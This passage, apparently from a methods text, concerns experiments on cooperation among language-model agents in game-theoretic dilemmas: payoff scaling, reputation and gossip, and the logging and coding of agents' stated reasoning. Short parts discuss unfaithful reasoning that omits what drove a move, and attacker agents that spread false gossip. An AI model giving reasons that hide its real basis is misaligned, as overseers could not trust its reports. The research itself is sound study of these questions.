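The large groups score higher in the collective-risk game than in the public goods game because of the scale, which runs from the worst possible total to the best. In the collective-risk game, each player either contributes or keeps 1 point, and everyone receives 2 points if at least half contribute. With 64 players, the worst result is 31 contributors, one short of the target, for a total of 33 points. The best is exactly 32 contributors, for a total of 160. If nobody contributes, the total is 64, which scores (64 − 33)/(160 − 33), or 24 per cent. In the public goods game, universal defection scores zero. The large groups, at 23 per cent and 4 per cent, therefore did about as badly in both games as if everyone had defected.

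Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups largely to chance groupings. A group of 4 is more likely than a group of 64 to contain only collective players, and such a group earns enough for others to copy its members. In the public goods game, players in larger groups also had a stronger incentive not to contribute. The experimenters always doubled the pot, so a player who contributed 1 point got back half a point in a group of 4 but only a thirty-second of a point in a group of 64. The experiment does not separate the effect of this incentive from the effect of chance groupings.

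Selection does not always reduce cooperation. *CoopEval* (2026) found that it increased cooperation when the games included mechanisms to support it (see "Recording reputation").

### Multiplying every payoff

Game theorists usually treat payoffs as utilities, numbers that represent everything a player cares about in an outcome. Multiplying all of a player's utilities by the same positive number changes only the units. The order of T, R, P and S stays the same, and the factor cancels out of the GRIM threshold, (T − R)/(T − P). It also cancels out of the replicator step above, so tit for tat would still grow from 50 to 59 per cent.

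A player whose utility equals its points has no reason to play differently when all the points are ten times larger. But scale matters in some models of imitation. In the one Willis and colleagues used, the chance of copying another player depends on the size of the payoff difference, so larger payoffs would make selection stronger. They avoided this by converting all payoffs to a scale from 0 to 1.

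Han and colleagues tested whether language models behave this way. They multiplied the penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10 by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of five models played ten-round matches against copies of itself in five languages, and the prompt included the number of rounds. The main experiment had 10,000 matches and 200,000 decisions. The table gives cooperation rates across all languages.

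| Model | Penalties × 0.01 | × 1 | × 1,000 | Lowest to highest across ten scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 45.2% | 40.1% | 37.1–45.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 43.8% | 57.6% | 65.3% | 43.8–68.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 79.2% | 77.4% | 68.2% | 68.2–87.2% |
| Qwen3 235B | 47.6% | 41.6% | 41.1% | 39.9–49.4% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27.4% | 80.9% | 86.5% | 27.4–91.0% |

Every model's cooperation varied with the payoff scale by more than chance would plausibly explain. Grok was the least cooperative of the five models at the smallest scale and the most cooperative at the original scale, so a different choice of units could change its rank from last to first. The five-model average varied by only 15 percentage points because some models cooperated more as the numbers grew and others cooperated less.

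The effect also depended on the language. As the factor rose from 0.01 to 2, GPT-5.4 Nano's cooperation rate increased from 45 to 90 per cent in English but fell from 75 to 60 per cent in French. Grok's cooperation rate varied by 86 percentage points in English and 38 in Chinese.

The program recorded a defection after three unreadable answers, but these entries are unlikely to explain the larger changes. The researchers set a tolerance of 2 per cent for them, and a rate near that limit could not account for Grok's range of 64 points. The changes also did not come only from reactions to a partner, because Grok's first moves, made before it had seen its partner move, already varied by 76 points.

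A model might care about something besides its penalties. Suppose an agent would accept an extra penalty of up to 3 to avoid betraying its partner. In a single round at the original scale, defecting saves it 2 or 4, depending on the other player's move. Dividing the penalties by ten reduces the saving to at most 0.4, so the agent cooperates. Multiplying them by ten raises the saving to at least 20, so the agent defects. A fixed concern for the partner should therefore make cooperation less common as the penalties grow. That could fit Gemini and Qwen, which cooperated less at the largest scale than at the smallest, but GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok cooperated more.

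Han and colleagues suggest several other explanations, including the way models process small decimals and differences in training. Their experiment cannot separate these, partly because reducing the penalties also changed how the numbers looked. At the two smallest scales, where no penalty exceeded 1, all five models cooperated more when instructed to be "selfish" than when instructed to be "cooperative". At larger scales this reversed for Claude and Gemini, but not for Qwen and Grok. The story in the prompt was about an interrogation, so they may have taken "cooperative" to mean helpful to the police.

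People's choices can also change with the amount of money at stake, though usually only modestly. That does not contradict the theory, because ten times the money isn't necessarily worth ten times as much to a person. Points in a prompt may not match their worth to an agent either, so a researcher can say that an agent passed up 2 points without claiming that it gave up 2 units of something it wanted.

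Calculations that treat points as utilities need more caution. In Pechon-Elkins and Chun's measure of strategic play, for instance, λ multiplies the expected payoff in points. If the experimenter multiplied all the points by ten and a model played exactly as before, its estimated λ would fall to a tenth of its original value. Comparing λ between games therefore requires payoffs in comparable units.

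Any claim about how cooperative a model is should also hold at more than one payoff scale. Testing this need not be expensive. Han and colleagues ran 2,000 matches per model, across ten scales and five languages, at a cost per model of between about 4 dollars for GPT-5.4 Nano and 67 dollars for Grok.

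## Recording reputation

The two players in the six-round match know each other only from their own dealings. When partners change, an agent meets strangers, and its choice may depend on what it hears about them. The record must then also include what each agent knew about the others.

### Reputation, memory, identity and trust

Reputation is information about a player's past conduct towards others that is available to a new partner. In the six-round match, A remembers that B defected in round 2, and if A acts on its own memory, that is direct reciprocity. If the program then pairs B with a newcomer and describes B's moves against A, the newcomer learns B's reputation, and acting on it is indirect reciprocity.

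A reputation requires an identity, usually a name that stays the same from round to round. If B returned under a new name, its old moves would still be in the log, but no partner would connect them with B. Names can also reveal more than the experimenter intends. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studies successive generations of agents, and one of its prompts pairs an agent in generation 3 with a partner called "1_3". The first digit seems to be the generation in which an agent joined, and only the better-earning half of each generation survived. An agent could therefore tell from the name that this partner had twice finished in the top half.

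The newcomer trusts B if it expects B to cooperate and is willing to act on that expectation. Reputation can inform trust without determining it, since a cautious player may distrust a partner with a perfect record and a generous one may trust a partner with no record. A program can log the information it gave the newcomer about B, but researchers have to infer whether the newcomer trusted B from its move or its stated reasons.

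### Image scoring and standing

Studies of reputation often use a version of the donation game in which only one player, the donor, decides whether to give up c so that the other, the recipient, gets b. The players then change partners, so the recipient cannot return the help, and the donor can benefit from helping only if other players hear of it.

Image scoring is the simplest way to turn conduct into a reputation. A player gains one point for helping and loses one for refusing. Players who use image scoring help any partner whose score is at or above a threshold, such as 0, and refuse everyone else.

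This works only if enough players know the scores. Let q be the chance that a donor knows its recipient's score, and suppose that donors who don't know it help anyway. A player who refuses saves c. When its own turn comes to receive, it loses b if the donor knows about the refusal, which has probability q. Helping is therefore better when

qb > c, or q > c/b

If helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3, cooperation can last only if q, the probability that the donor knows the recipient's reputation, is above one third. GRIM can sustain cooperation in a repeated game only if the continuation probability is above the same ratio. A defector may escape punishment in a repeated game because the match ends, and in this game because the next donor doesn't know about the defection.

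This example shows a flaw in image scoring. Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan all start with a score of 0 and in good standing. Ben refuses to help Ann. Cara then becomes Ben's donor and refuses to help him because of his score. Dan then becomes Cara's donor.

| Event | Image scoring | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Ben refuses Ann | Ben falls from 0 to −1 | Ben becomes bad, because Ann was good |
| Cara refuses Ben | Cara falls from 0 to −1 | Cara stays good, because Ben was bad |
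| Dan meets Cara | Dan refuses and falls to −1 | Dan helps and stays good |

Image scoring counts Cara's refusal against her, although she followed the rule. With c = 1 and b = 3, she saved 1 by refusing Ben and lost the 3 that Dan would have given her. Dan's score falls too, so his next donor will refuse him, and Ben's one unprovoked refusal leads to more refusals throughout the group. A standing rule also takes into account whom the donor refused, so Cara's refusal doesn't count against her and the punishment stops with Ben.

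Cara could have protected her image score by helping Ben. Players who help everybody are second-order free riders, because they leave others to punish those who never help. Vallinder and Hughes explain that image scorers and unconditional helpers earn the same when no other types of player are present, so nothing stops unconditional helpers from becoming the majority. Players who never help can then enter and exploit them.

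Standing rules come in several versions. Vallinder and Hughes cite theoretical work that found eight rules that can sustain cooperation with only two labels, good and bad. All eight require a good player to refuse to help a bad one, and excuse the good player for doing so. They can differ on other points, such as how a bad player becomes good again. In the version that *CoopEval* uses in a proof, a bad player stays bad permanently, whereas under image scoring Ben could get back to 0 by helping once.

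Standing also requires more information. To judge Cara, Dan has to know whether Ben was bad when she refused him. That depends on Ann's standing when Ben refused her, and so on back to the first round.

### What to log

The table lists what a researcher needs in order to check a reputation, with Cara's refusal as the example.

| Item | What to save | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Round, donor, recipient, executed move and its status | Round 2: Cara refused Ben; valid answer |
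| Scoring rule | The code, with the starting value, the threshold and any way to recover | Standing; everyone starts good; bad is permanent |
| Scores | Each player's score before and after the event | Cara good, then good; Ben bad throughout |
| Information shown | The exact text about the partner, who received it and in which round | Cara's prompt in round 2 listed Ben's refusal |
| Gossip | Every message in full, with its author and readers | Ben's complaint about Cara, which Dan read in round 3 |

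A final score is not enough because different histories can produce the same score. Ben and Cara both end with an image score of −1, but Ben refused to help a good player and Cara refused to help a bad one, so a reader can't work out their standing from the scores alone. A score of 0 after six decisions fits 20 different orders of helping and refusing, not counting differences in who the partners were.

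Final scores also hide technical failures. Suppose a newcomer meets B after the six-round match and counts each cooperative move as help. B has cooperated twice and defected four times, for a score of −2. If its answer in round 5 had arrived, it would have cooperated three times and defected three times, for a score of 0. A newcomer with a threshold of 0 would therefore refuse B because of one empty response that it did not see. Under a rule with permanent labels, a single parser default could exclude an agent for the rest of the run. The researcher can find and correct such an error only if the log includes the underlying events and their status.

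The timing matters because a player can punish only what it knows about. If Cara's prompt did not mention Ben's refusal, she was not punishing him, even though a rule based only on the events would excuse her. The record should also include everything else the prompt reveals about a partner. In Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, donors saw how many units the recipient owned, and an agent that keeps more for itself will tend to own more.

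### Reputation against other mechanisms

*CoopEval*, published at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares reputation with other mechanisms that could support cooperation. It tested six agents: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning, the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and a small open Qwen3 model. The prompt told each of them to maximise its own points. They played four dilemmas:

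- The Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. This is also a donation game in which both players decide at once, with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2.
- A public goods game with three players and a factor of 1.5.
- The traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers match, both receive that many points. Otherwise the player with the lower number receives it plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Both could have 5, but undercutting the other pays until both are at 2.
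- A trust game, in which one player decides whether to invest more while the other decides whether to share the returns. Both get 10 if the first invests and the second shares, and 4 if neither does. An investor whose partner keeps everything gets 0.

The agents played each dilemma once with no mechanism and then under five mechanisms. With repetition, they kept the same partners and saw the last three rounds. With simple reputation, they met randomly chosen partners each round and saw each partner's last three rounds. Higher-order reputation added the histories of the partner's earlier partners, and of those players' partners. With mediation, an agent could delegate its move to a mediator with a published plan, such as cooperating if both players delegate and defecting if only one does. With contracts, the players could agree on payments between them that depended on their moves. The agents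 proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

For the repetition and reputation mechanisms, the prompt specified an 80 per cent chance of another round. Each combination of game, mechanism and players ran three times, for a total of more than 50,000 decisions. The table gives the average payoffs, normalised as described under "Recording payoffs". The figures for single games are calculated from the paper's unscaled averages.

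| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| Simple reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
| Higher-order reputation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

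Reputation did worse than repetition in all four games, but its results varied more between games than the averages show. Simple reputation achieved two thirds of the possible gain in the trust game but did worse than no mechanism in the traveller's dilemma. Higher-order reputation did worse than simple reputation in every game, though the margin was wide only in the trust game.

The researchers also ran a stag hunt as a check and left it out of the averages. The agents earned 4.96 points out of 5 with simple reputation and 4.89 with higher-order reputation, more than under any other mechanism and well above the 3.67 they earned without any mechanism. The agents could therefore reach the best outcome with changing partners in a game where they had nothing to gain by deviating from it.

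In theory, reputation should also have worked in the dilemmas. An agent that defects against a cooperator in this Prisoner's Dilemma gains 1 point. Its defection stays visible for three rounds, and if each new partner defects in response, the agent loses 1 point per round. Given the chance that each round takes place, the expected loss is 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512, or about 1.95 points. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium even with this short history, although universal defection is one too, as in other repeated games.

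### Less cooperation with partners who had cooperated

*CoopEval* found, strangely, that under reputation, agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history yet. Agents did punish defection, defecting 80 to 100 per cent of the time against partners who had just defected.

Every agent has a blank record in the first round and none has one later, so comparing partners with and without a record also compares the first round with later ones. By round five, an agent may have met several defectors and stopped cooperating with the whole group, including the partners who cooperate. A researcher could separate the effect of a partner's record from the effect of earlier rounds by introducing new agents halfway through and comparing partners with and without a record in the same round.

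The difference between early and late rounds may also help explain why the payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma under simple reputation fell as the continuation probability rose. The normalised payoff was 0.54 at a probability of 0.7, 0.41 at 0.8 and 0.32 at 0.9. The researchers call this counterintuitive, because a longer future should make a good reputation more valuable. But in the main experiment, every match ran for 15 rounds instead of ending at random, and the program weighted each round by how likely it was to occur. The first round counts for about 30 per cent of the result at 0.7, 20 per cent at 0.8 and little more than 10 per cent at 0.9. If agents cooperate most before anyone has a history, a lower continuation probability raises the reported payoff even when no agent changes its play.

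In the public goods game and the traveller's dilemma, all agents except the two Gemini models free-rode or undercut their partners in 50 to 100 per cent of first rounds in the reputation condition. Many agents therefore started with a record that gave others a reason to defect.

### What the comparison leaves open

The researchers acknowledge that three repetitions are too few for firm conclusions about a single model in a single game, so they rely on averages. They tested only general-purpose models, and agents built or trained for such games might do better. Contracts also benefit from moving points between players and binding everyone who signs, which is impossible where the parties cannot transfer what they value or enforce the agreement.

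Tewolde notes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that his benchmark compares particular versions of the mechanisms, and that other versions could produce a different ranking. The vote may have helped mediation and contracts by settling on one proposal for everyone. Under reputation, the agents received histories but had no way to agree on what counted as good conduct. If Dan applies image scoring and Cara expects him to apply standing, she will punish Ben and lose Dan's help.

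The agents' explanations fit this account, since they expressed uncertainty about the other players in 58 per cent of decisions under reputation, far more often than under any other mechanism ("Recording stated reasoning" describes the coding). *CoopEval* also contrasts its ranking with an experiment by Dufwenberg and colleagues (2001), in which people tended to give more under indirect than under direct reciprocity. The comparison is loose because the people in that experiment were passing on help they had received rather than rewarding a partner's good record.

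Under replicator dynamics, in which models that earn more become more common, the average payoff rose to 0.992 with repetition, 1.000 with mediation and 0.999 with contracts, and fell to 0.021 with no mechanism. The researchers could not run the same calculation for reputation because it needs the payoffs from fixed match-ups, and reputation mixes the players in every round. It is therefore unknown whether reputation would have caught up with the other three mechanisms under selection.

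### Reputation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes had already built selection into a reputation experiment. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all now old. Twelve agents running on the same model each wrote a strategy and then played twelve rounds of a donation game. Each began with 10 units. A donor could give away any part of its holdings, and the recipient received twice that amount. No agent met the same partner twice or knew how many rounds there would be. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. A run lasted ten generations, and each model had five runs.

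A donor saw what share of its holdings the recipient had given away the last time it was a donor, and to whom. The donor also saw what that earlier partner had given in the round before, and so on for up to three rounds. This history included only one act by the recipient, so the donor could not calculate an image score. It could apply a rough version of standing by checking whether a recipient who gave little had faced a partner who also gave little.

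Only Claude's groups became reliably more cooperative over the generations. In each model's best run, the average share that donors gave away grew by 4.35 per cent a generation for Claude and 1.23 per cent for Gemini, and shrank by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. Cooperation failed to grow in two of Claude's five runs, where the first generation had given away 44 and 47 per cent on average, compared with 50, 53 and 54 per cent in the three successful runs. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot grow if it starts below some level, but five runs are too few to establish such a threshold.

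The study's main measure, the average number of units held at the end, magnifies differences in generosity. If every donor gave away everything, the average would be 15 units after the first round and would double in each of the other eleven, reaching 30,720. If donors always gave 80 per cent, the final average would be about 5,400 units, and if they always gave 20 per cent, about 37. Giving four times as large a share thus produces about 145 times as much wealth. In a short version of the study with the same title (Vallinder and Hughes, 2025), the chart scales end at 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o. Those gaps are real, but the share that donors gave away is a better measure of how differently the models behaved.

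In another version, donors could also punish a recipient by spending units to destroy twice as many of the recipient's. Claude's groups ended up richer, although they punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. Gemini's groups punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters and became much poorer.

### Reputation through gossip

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaced the automatic history with gossip. In its donation game, too, partners never meet twice, and agents alternate between giving and receiving. Only the donor and the recipient see what the donor does. The recipient then picks one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism, and writes a message about the donor that all agents can read from then on.

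The prompt told agents to maximise their long-run payoff with a discount factor of 0.99, which works like a continuation probability. If everyone helps, a donor can expect to pay c now, receive b in the next round, pay c in the one after, and so on:

−c + γb − γ²c + … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²)

If recipients report truthfully and nobody helps a known defector, a donor who refuses gets nothing from then on. Helping is therefore worthwhile when the discount factor γ is at least c/b. Without gossip, no future partner learns of a refusal, so universal refusal is the only equilibrium.

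The table shows the share of decisions in which donors helped, averaged over five runs for each model. Zhu and colleagues classify the first four as chat models and the others as reasoning models.

| Model | Without gossip | With gossip |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning off | 0% | 94% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% |
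| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning on | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |

Across the eight models, the average rate of helping rose from under 6 per cent to 86 per cent once agents could gossip. Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond more to incentives than chat models do. When agents knew which round would be the last, and refusing was again the only equilibrium, the reasoning models mostly refused to help despite the gossip, while some chat models kept helping. But in the game with no known end, the two groups helped about equally often when they could gossip, at 85 per cent for the reasoning models and 87 per cent for the chat models.

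The prompt called the game infinite, but the average image score was −4 when agents always refused and 4 when they always helped, so each agent made only about four decisions as a donor. Zhu and colleagues calculated these scores afterwards to measure the outcome, and the agents never saw them. A paper that reports image scores should state whether the agents saw them during the game or whether they were only used to measure the outcome.

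Some agents sent inaccurate messages, praising defectors or criticising players who had helped. Cooperation mostly survived this, as well as more deliberate attacks. In one test, two attackers always refused to help, praised each other and spread false criticism of everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and stopped helping players who kept refusing.

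Another test replaced the messages with a single digit, 1 or 0. Cooperation fell sharply when the prompt did not say which digit meant approval. Even when it did, several models cooperated less than with full messages. A log that reduces gossip to "positive" or "negative" therefore omits information that affects play. Tone also matters, because when a donor refused, reasoning models mostly responded with criticism and chat models with neutral comments.

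Part of the increase may come from the wording of the prompts rather than the messages, though. Donors in the gossip condition were also told that the recipient would publish a permanent message about them, whereas donors in the other condition were told that nobody else would observe their action. A control group that received the gossip reminder but could not read any messages would show how much the reminder contributed.

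### Why the results differ

The three studies reach very different levels of cooperation, and their designs differ in several ways at once.

| | *CoopEval* | Vallinder and Hughes | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information about the partner | Moves and points in the last three rounds, with or without those of earlier partners | Its last gift, and up to two gifts further back along the chain | Public messages from all earlier rounds |
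| Same partner again | Possible | Never | Never |
| Group | Different models together | One model | One model |
| Selection | None under reputation | Ten generations | None |
| Result | 0.32 or 0.23 of the possible gain | Rising for Claude, falling for GPT-4o | 86% of decisions with gossip |

The amount of information cannot fully explain these results, because adding more had opposite effects. In *CoopEval*, adding the histories of earlier partners reduced the payoff. But when Vallinder and Hughes cut the chain from three gifts to one, Claude's cooperation increased less. Their full chain fits into three short sentences, while an example of the higher-order prompt in *CoopEval* is a long tree of nested matches. Both results could be true if agents benefit from knowing why a partner refused but lose track when the reason is deep in a long record of matches.

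How the information is presented probably matters more. Gossip includes a judgment, so an agent that reads harsh criticism of a donor learns that the donor refused and that at least one other player disapproves. The agents in *CoopEval* saw only the moves and had to judge them without knowing how others would. The test with unexplained digits supports this explanation, since cooperation collapsed in the same game when agents had signals but no agreed meaning for them.

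The matching rule does not explain why cooperation was lower in *CoopEval* than in the other two studies. Partners in *CoopEval* could meet again, and one example prompt lists the same two agents playing each other in consecutive rounds. This leaves some room for direct reciprocity, which should have raised cooperation. Simultaneous moves alone do not explain the difference either. Zhu and colleagues also ran a Prisoner's Dilemma with simultaneous moves and gossip, and DeepSeek-V3.1 with reasoning cooperated in every round there too, although Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated only 23 per cent of the time.

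Selection helps explain Claude's success in Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, where cooperation built up over generations. The groups in *CoopEval* did not undergo selection, so a direct comparison with them is unfair. Selection is neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation, since the gossiping agents cooperated without it and GPT-4o's groups became less generous under it.

The choice of model clearly matters, because models behaved differently within each study, but a model's level of cooperation is not fixed. GPT-4o was the least generous model in Vallinder and Hughes' experiment, yet it was the only one in *CoopEval* that still cooperated about half the time in most games with no mechanism. Mixing models may also affect cooperation. Agents that run on the same model are likely to interpret the record in the same way. In a mixed group, a few agents that defect or play at random can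 spoil the records of many others, and GPT-4o sometimes randomised on purpose to stay unpredictable.

The incentives were stronger in the gossip study too. Its agents had a discount factor of 0.99 and a permanent public log. In *CoopEval*, a defection dropped out of the partner's history after three rounds, if the match lasted that long. Zhu and colleagues found that cooperation generally increased with the discount factor, especially among reasoning models.

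None of the eight models in the gossip study is among the six agents in *CoopEval*, so the published results cannot separate these explanations. A researcher could test them by running the same agents with the same partners and payoffs and varying only the text about the partner: a bare history, the same history with a standing rule for interpreting it, or a message from the previous partner. If the rule alone raised cooperation, the missing norm would be the likely cause of the poor results for reputation. If it did not, the next step would be to repeat the test in groups where every agent runs on the same model.

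## Recording stated reasoning

An agent's moves seldom show why it made them, so researchers also read what the agent wrote. In *CoopEval*, for example, agents in the reputation setting often expressed uncertainty about the other players, which may help explain why they cooperated so little. How much such text can explain depends on when the agent wrote it and for whom.

### Four kinds of text

Logs often store several kinds of text in one field called "reasoning".

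| Text | Can it affect the move? | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the move | Yes, since the model chooses with this text in view | It may leave out something that mattered |
| Explanation requested afterwards | Only later moves, if it stays in the prompt | The model may work out a plausible reason from the record |
| Message to another player | Yes, and the other player's moves too | The sender may want to influence the reader |
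| Provider's summary of hidden reasoning | No, although the hidden reasoning can | The researcher cannot see what the summary omits or rewords |

The six-round match shows why a log must label whether reasoning was stated before or after a move. B's answer in round 5 was empty, so the program entered a defection for it. If the researcher later asks B why it defected, B will see the defection in its history and may reply that it was guarding against another defection like A's in round 3. That explanation would sound sensible, but B never chose the move. If the program had asked B for its reasoning before each move, the log would have shown none for round 5.

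Messages need their own label because they are written for another player to read. Game theorists call non-binding talk before a game "cheap talk", and in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, defection remains the dominant move despite it. A promise to cooperate is therefore evidence of what the sender wanted its partner to read, and the sender's private reasoning may contradict it.

A program can also fail to save the reasoning at all. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker, and one of them, DeepSeek-Reasoner, returned its reasoning in a separate field from its answer. If the program had saved only the answer, the model would have appeared to hardly ever explain itself. Besides the kind of text, a log should therefore record which field the text came from, whether it is complete, what request produced it, who could read it and whether it appeared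 in later prompts.

### Asking for reasons can change the move

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube compared their model's choices with and without reasoning. They gave it the history of a match and recorded the probability of each move twice, first when it was forced to choose immediately and again after it had finished reasoning. The table shows their results converted to the probability of cooperating.

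| Opponent | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 73% | 17% |
| ALLD | 66% | 6% |
| Random | 68% | 13% |
| Tit for tat | 71% | 35% |

Without reasoning, the model leaned towards cooperation about equally with all four opponents. Reasoning made it defect more against each of them, which was the better choice against the first three and the worse one against tit for tat. The same model with the same prompt can therefore look cooperative or uncooperative depending on whether it writes out its reasoning before choosing a move. These figures do not show how whole matches would have gone without reasoning, because a model that never reasoned would have built up a different history of moves.

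The effect is sometimes smaller. In *CoopEval*, Gemini 3 Flash earned similar amounts with and without reasoning under most mechanisms. Wang told three models either to think step by step or to give only the action. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed a simple reference strategy in 61 per cent of decisions when it reasoned and 53 per cent when it did not, while the other two models changed by a percentage point or less. One of those two, DeepSeek-Reasoner, reasons whether or not the prompt asks it to.

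*Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports more free-riding by reasoning models than by traditional ones in public goods games. The models also differ in training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of writing reasons. To isolate it, researchers have to run the same model with and without written reasoning, and they should do this whenever they add a reasoning field to an older experimental design.

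### Turning text into data

Studies can produce thousands of explanations, so researchers sort them using a coding scheme, which is a list of defined categories. Coders, who may be people or language models, then assign the fitting categories to each explanation.

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, collected 31,949 moves with a short rationale for each. They ran seven tournaments in which models from OpenAI and Google, and in one case Anthropic, played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against established strategies and each other. All the models are now old; the newest is Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt stated the chance that the match would end after each round (10, 25 or 75 per cent) and asked for reasoning followed by C or D.

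Payne and Alloui-Cros used two language models, a Gemini and a Claude, to code a random tenth of the rationales. The models classified each rationale by whether it referred to the length of the match (explicitly, implicitly or not at all) and whether it contained a hypothesis about the opponent. The two models agreed on 84.0 per cent of the codes for match length and 86.6 per cent of those for the opponent.

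Raw agreement can flatter coders who give the same answer most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Gemini found a hypothesis about the opponent in 73.0 per cent of rationales and Claude in 85.5 per cent. Two coders answering at random with those frequencies would agree in 0.730 × 0.855 + 0.270 × 0.145, or 66 per cent of cases. Kappa is therefore (0.866 − 0.663)/(1 − 0.663), or 0.60, which Payne and Alloui-Cros call moderate. For match length it was 0.75, although raw agreement was lower. (Their description of the method gives a single kappa of 0.79, which matches neither.)

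The coders disagreed about what counts as modelling the opponent. Suppose A writes before round 3, "B defected last round, so I will defect." Claude would count this as modelling the opponent because A reacts to B's conduct. Gemini would not, because A doesn't say what kind of player B is. Better instructions, ideally with examples of borderline cases, could have settled this before the coding began.

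Agreement between coders also does not reveal mistakes that they share or that enter later. In one table, Payne and Alloui-Cros report that Google's models mentioned the length of the match in 95 per cent of rationales and OpenAI's in 76 per cent. In another, the counts for the separate tournament conditions add up to 70 per cent for Google and 58 per cent for OpenAI. Both tables use only codes on which the two coders agreed, so the figures in at least one table must measure something other than what its heading describes.

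*CoopEval* used a finer scheme, with 15 categories of justification and GPT-5.2 as the judge. The table groups them by subject.

| Subject | Categories |
|---|---|
| Payoffs | One's own payoff; everyone's total; equality; beating the other player |
| Other players | Reciprocity; trust; influencing their later moves; uncertainty about them; social norms |
| How to decide | Game-theoretic equilibrium; avoiding risk; exploring or exploiting; being easy to read; weighing several aspects |
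| Understanding | Confusion about the rules |

The judge could assign several categories to one response. For example, "B defected, so I will defect to make it cooperate next time" counts as both reciprocity and an attempt to influence B. The percentages therefore do not add up to 100, and a common category is not necessarily the main reason. Equality, competitiveness, norms, legibility and confusion about the rules almost never appeared.

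The most common reason agents gave was their own payoff, which about 90 per cent of responses appealed to in the public goods game. This may partly echo the prompt, which told every agent to maximise its own points. The reason also does not show whether an agent cooperated or defected, because agents that cooperated under the various mechanisms also most often cited their own payoff and equilibrium.

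GPT-5.2 was also one of the six agents, so it judged its own reasoning as well as its competitors'. A second judge from another company would show whether this affected the judgments. People should also code a sample without seeing the agent's name or move, because a coder who knows that an agent defected may read distrust into a neutral sentence.

### Did the stated reason cause the move?

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the move. When an agent gives a reason for defecting and then defects, the reason caused the defection only if the agent would have been less likely to defect without it. Something in the game's history might have produced both the text and the move, or the model might already have been certain to defect before it wrote anything.

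Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the stated rationale affects the move, because the model writes the rationale first and generates both in one continuous text. This shows that the rationale could have affected the move, but the model could also see the match history, which could have affected the move directly.

The evidence is also correlational. After an opponent defected, OpenAI's models retaliated 76 per cent of the time when their rationale was coded as modelling the opponent, and never when it was not. But a model that retaliates will usually mention the defection it is responding to, and both coders may count that mention as modelling the opponent. The category would then partly record the decision it is supposed to explain.

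Including opening moves also distorts these comparisons. In the first round, models have not yet seen the opponent act, and most begin by cooperating. Rationales without a hypothesis about the opponent will therefore tend to accompany cooperation, whether or not writing such a hypothesis affects the move.

Mistakes in the rationales are better evidence of whether stated reasoning affects a model's moves. In the tournament with a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, matches last 1.33 rounds on average, and Gemini defected almost every time. In one rationale, however, it put the expected length at four rounds, argued that cooperation would be worthwhile over a match of that length, and cooperated. Four rounds would be the average if the chance of continuing were 75 per cent, which is high enough for GRIM to sustain cooperation. The actual chance of continuing, 25 per cent, is too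 low, so the move fits Gemini's mistaken figure rather than the one in the prompt.

But this was the only coded case in that tournament in which Gemini mentioned the horizon and cooperated. A model already inclined to cooperate might also make an error that supports cooperation. To find out whether the error or the inclination came first, a researcher could insert the wrong figure into other rationales and see whether the moves change.

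Stated reasons can also be unfaithful because they leave something out. Wang describes earlier experiments in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) added features to prompts to bias models towards particular answers. The models' explanations did not mention the features that had influenced them. A list of stated reasons may therefore be accurate but omit the one that decided the move.

### Probing the reasoning after each sentence

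Tirapongprasert and colleagues looked for the point at which a model's decision forms. They had one open model with 14 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, play 250 matches of 30 rounds each. It played 50 matches against each of five fixed opponents: ALLC, ALLD, Random, tit for tat and GRIM. The prompt did not name the game or the opponent's strategy.

They split the reasoning for each move into sentences. After each sentence, they cut the text off and asked the model two multiple-choice questions: which of the five strategies is the opponent using, and will you cooperate or defect? They recorded the probability the model gave to each option. "Belief" here means only the probability the model gave to an opponent strategy.

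The table shows how often the model identified its opponent, and how far through the reasoning its belief typically settled.

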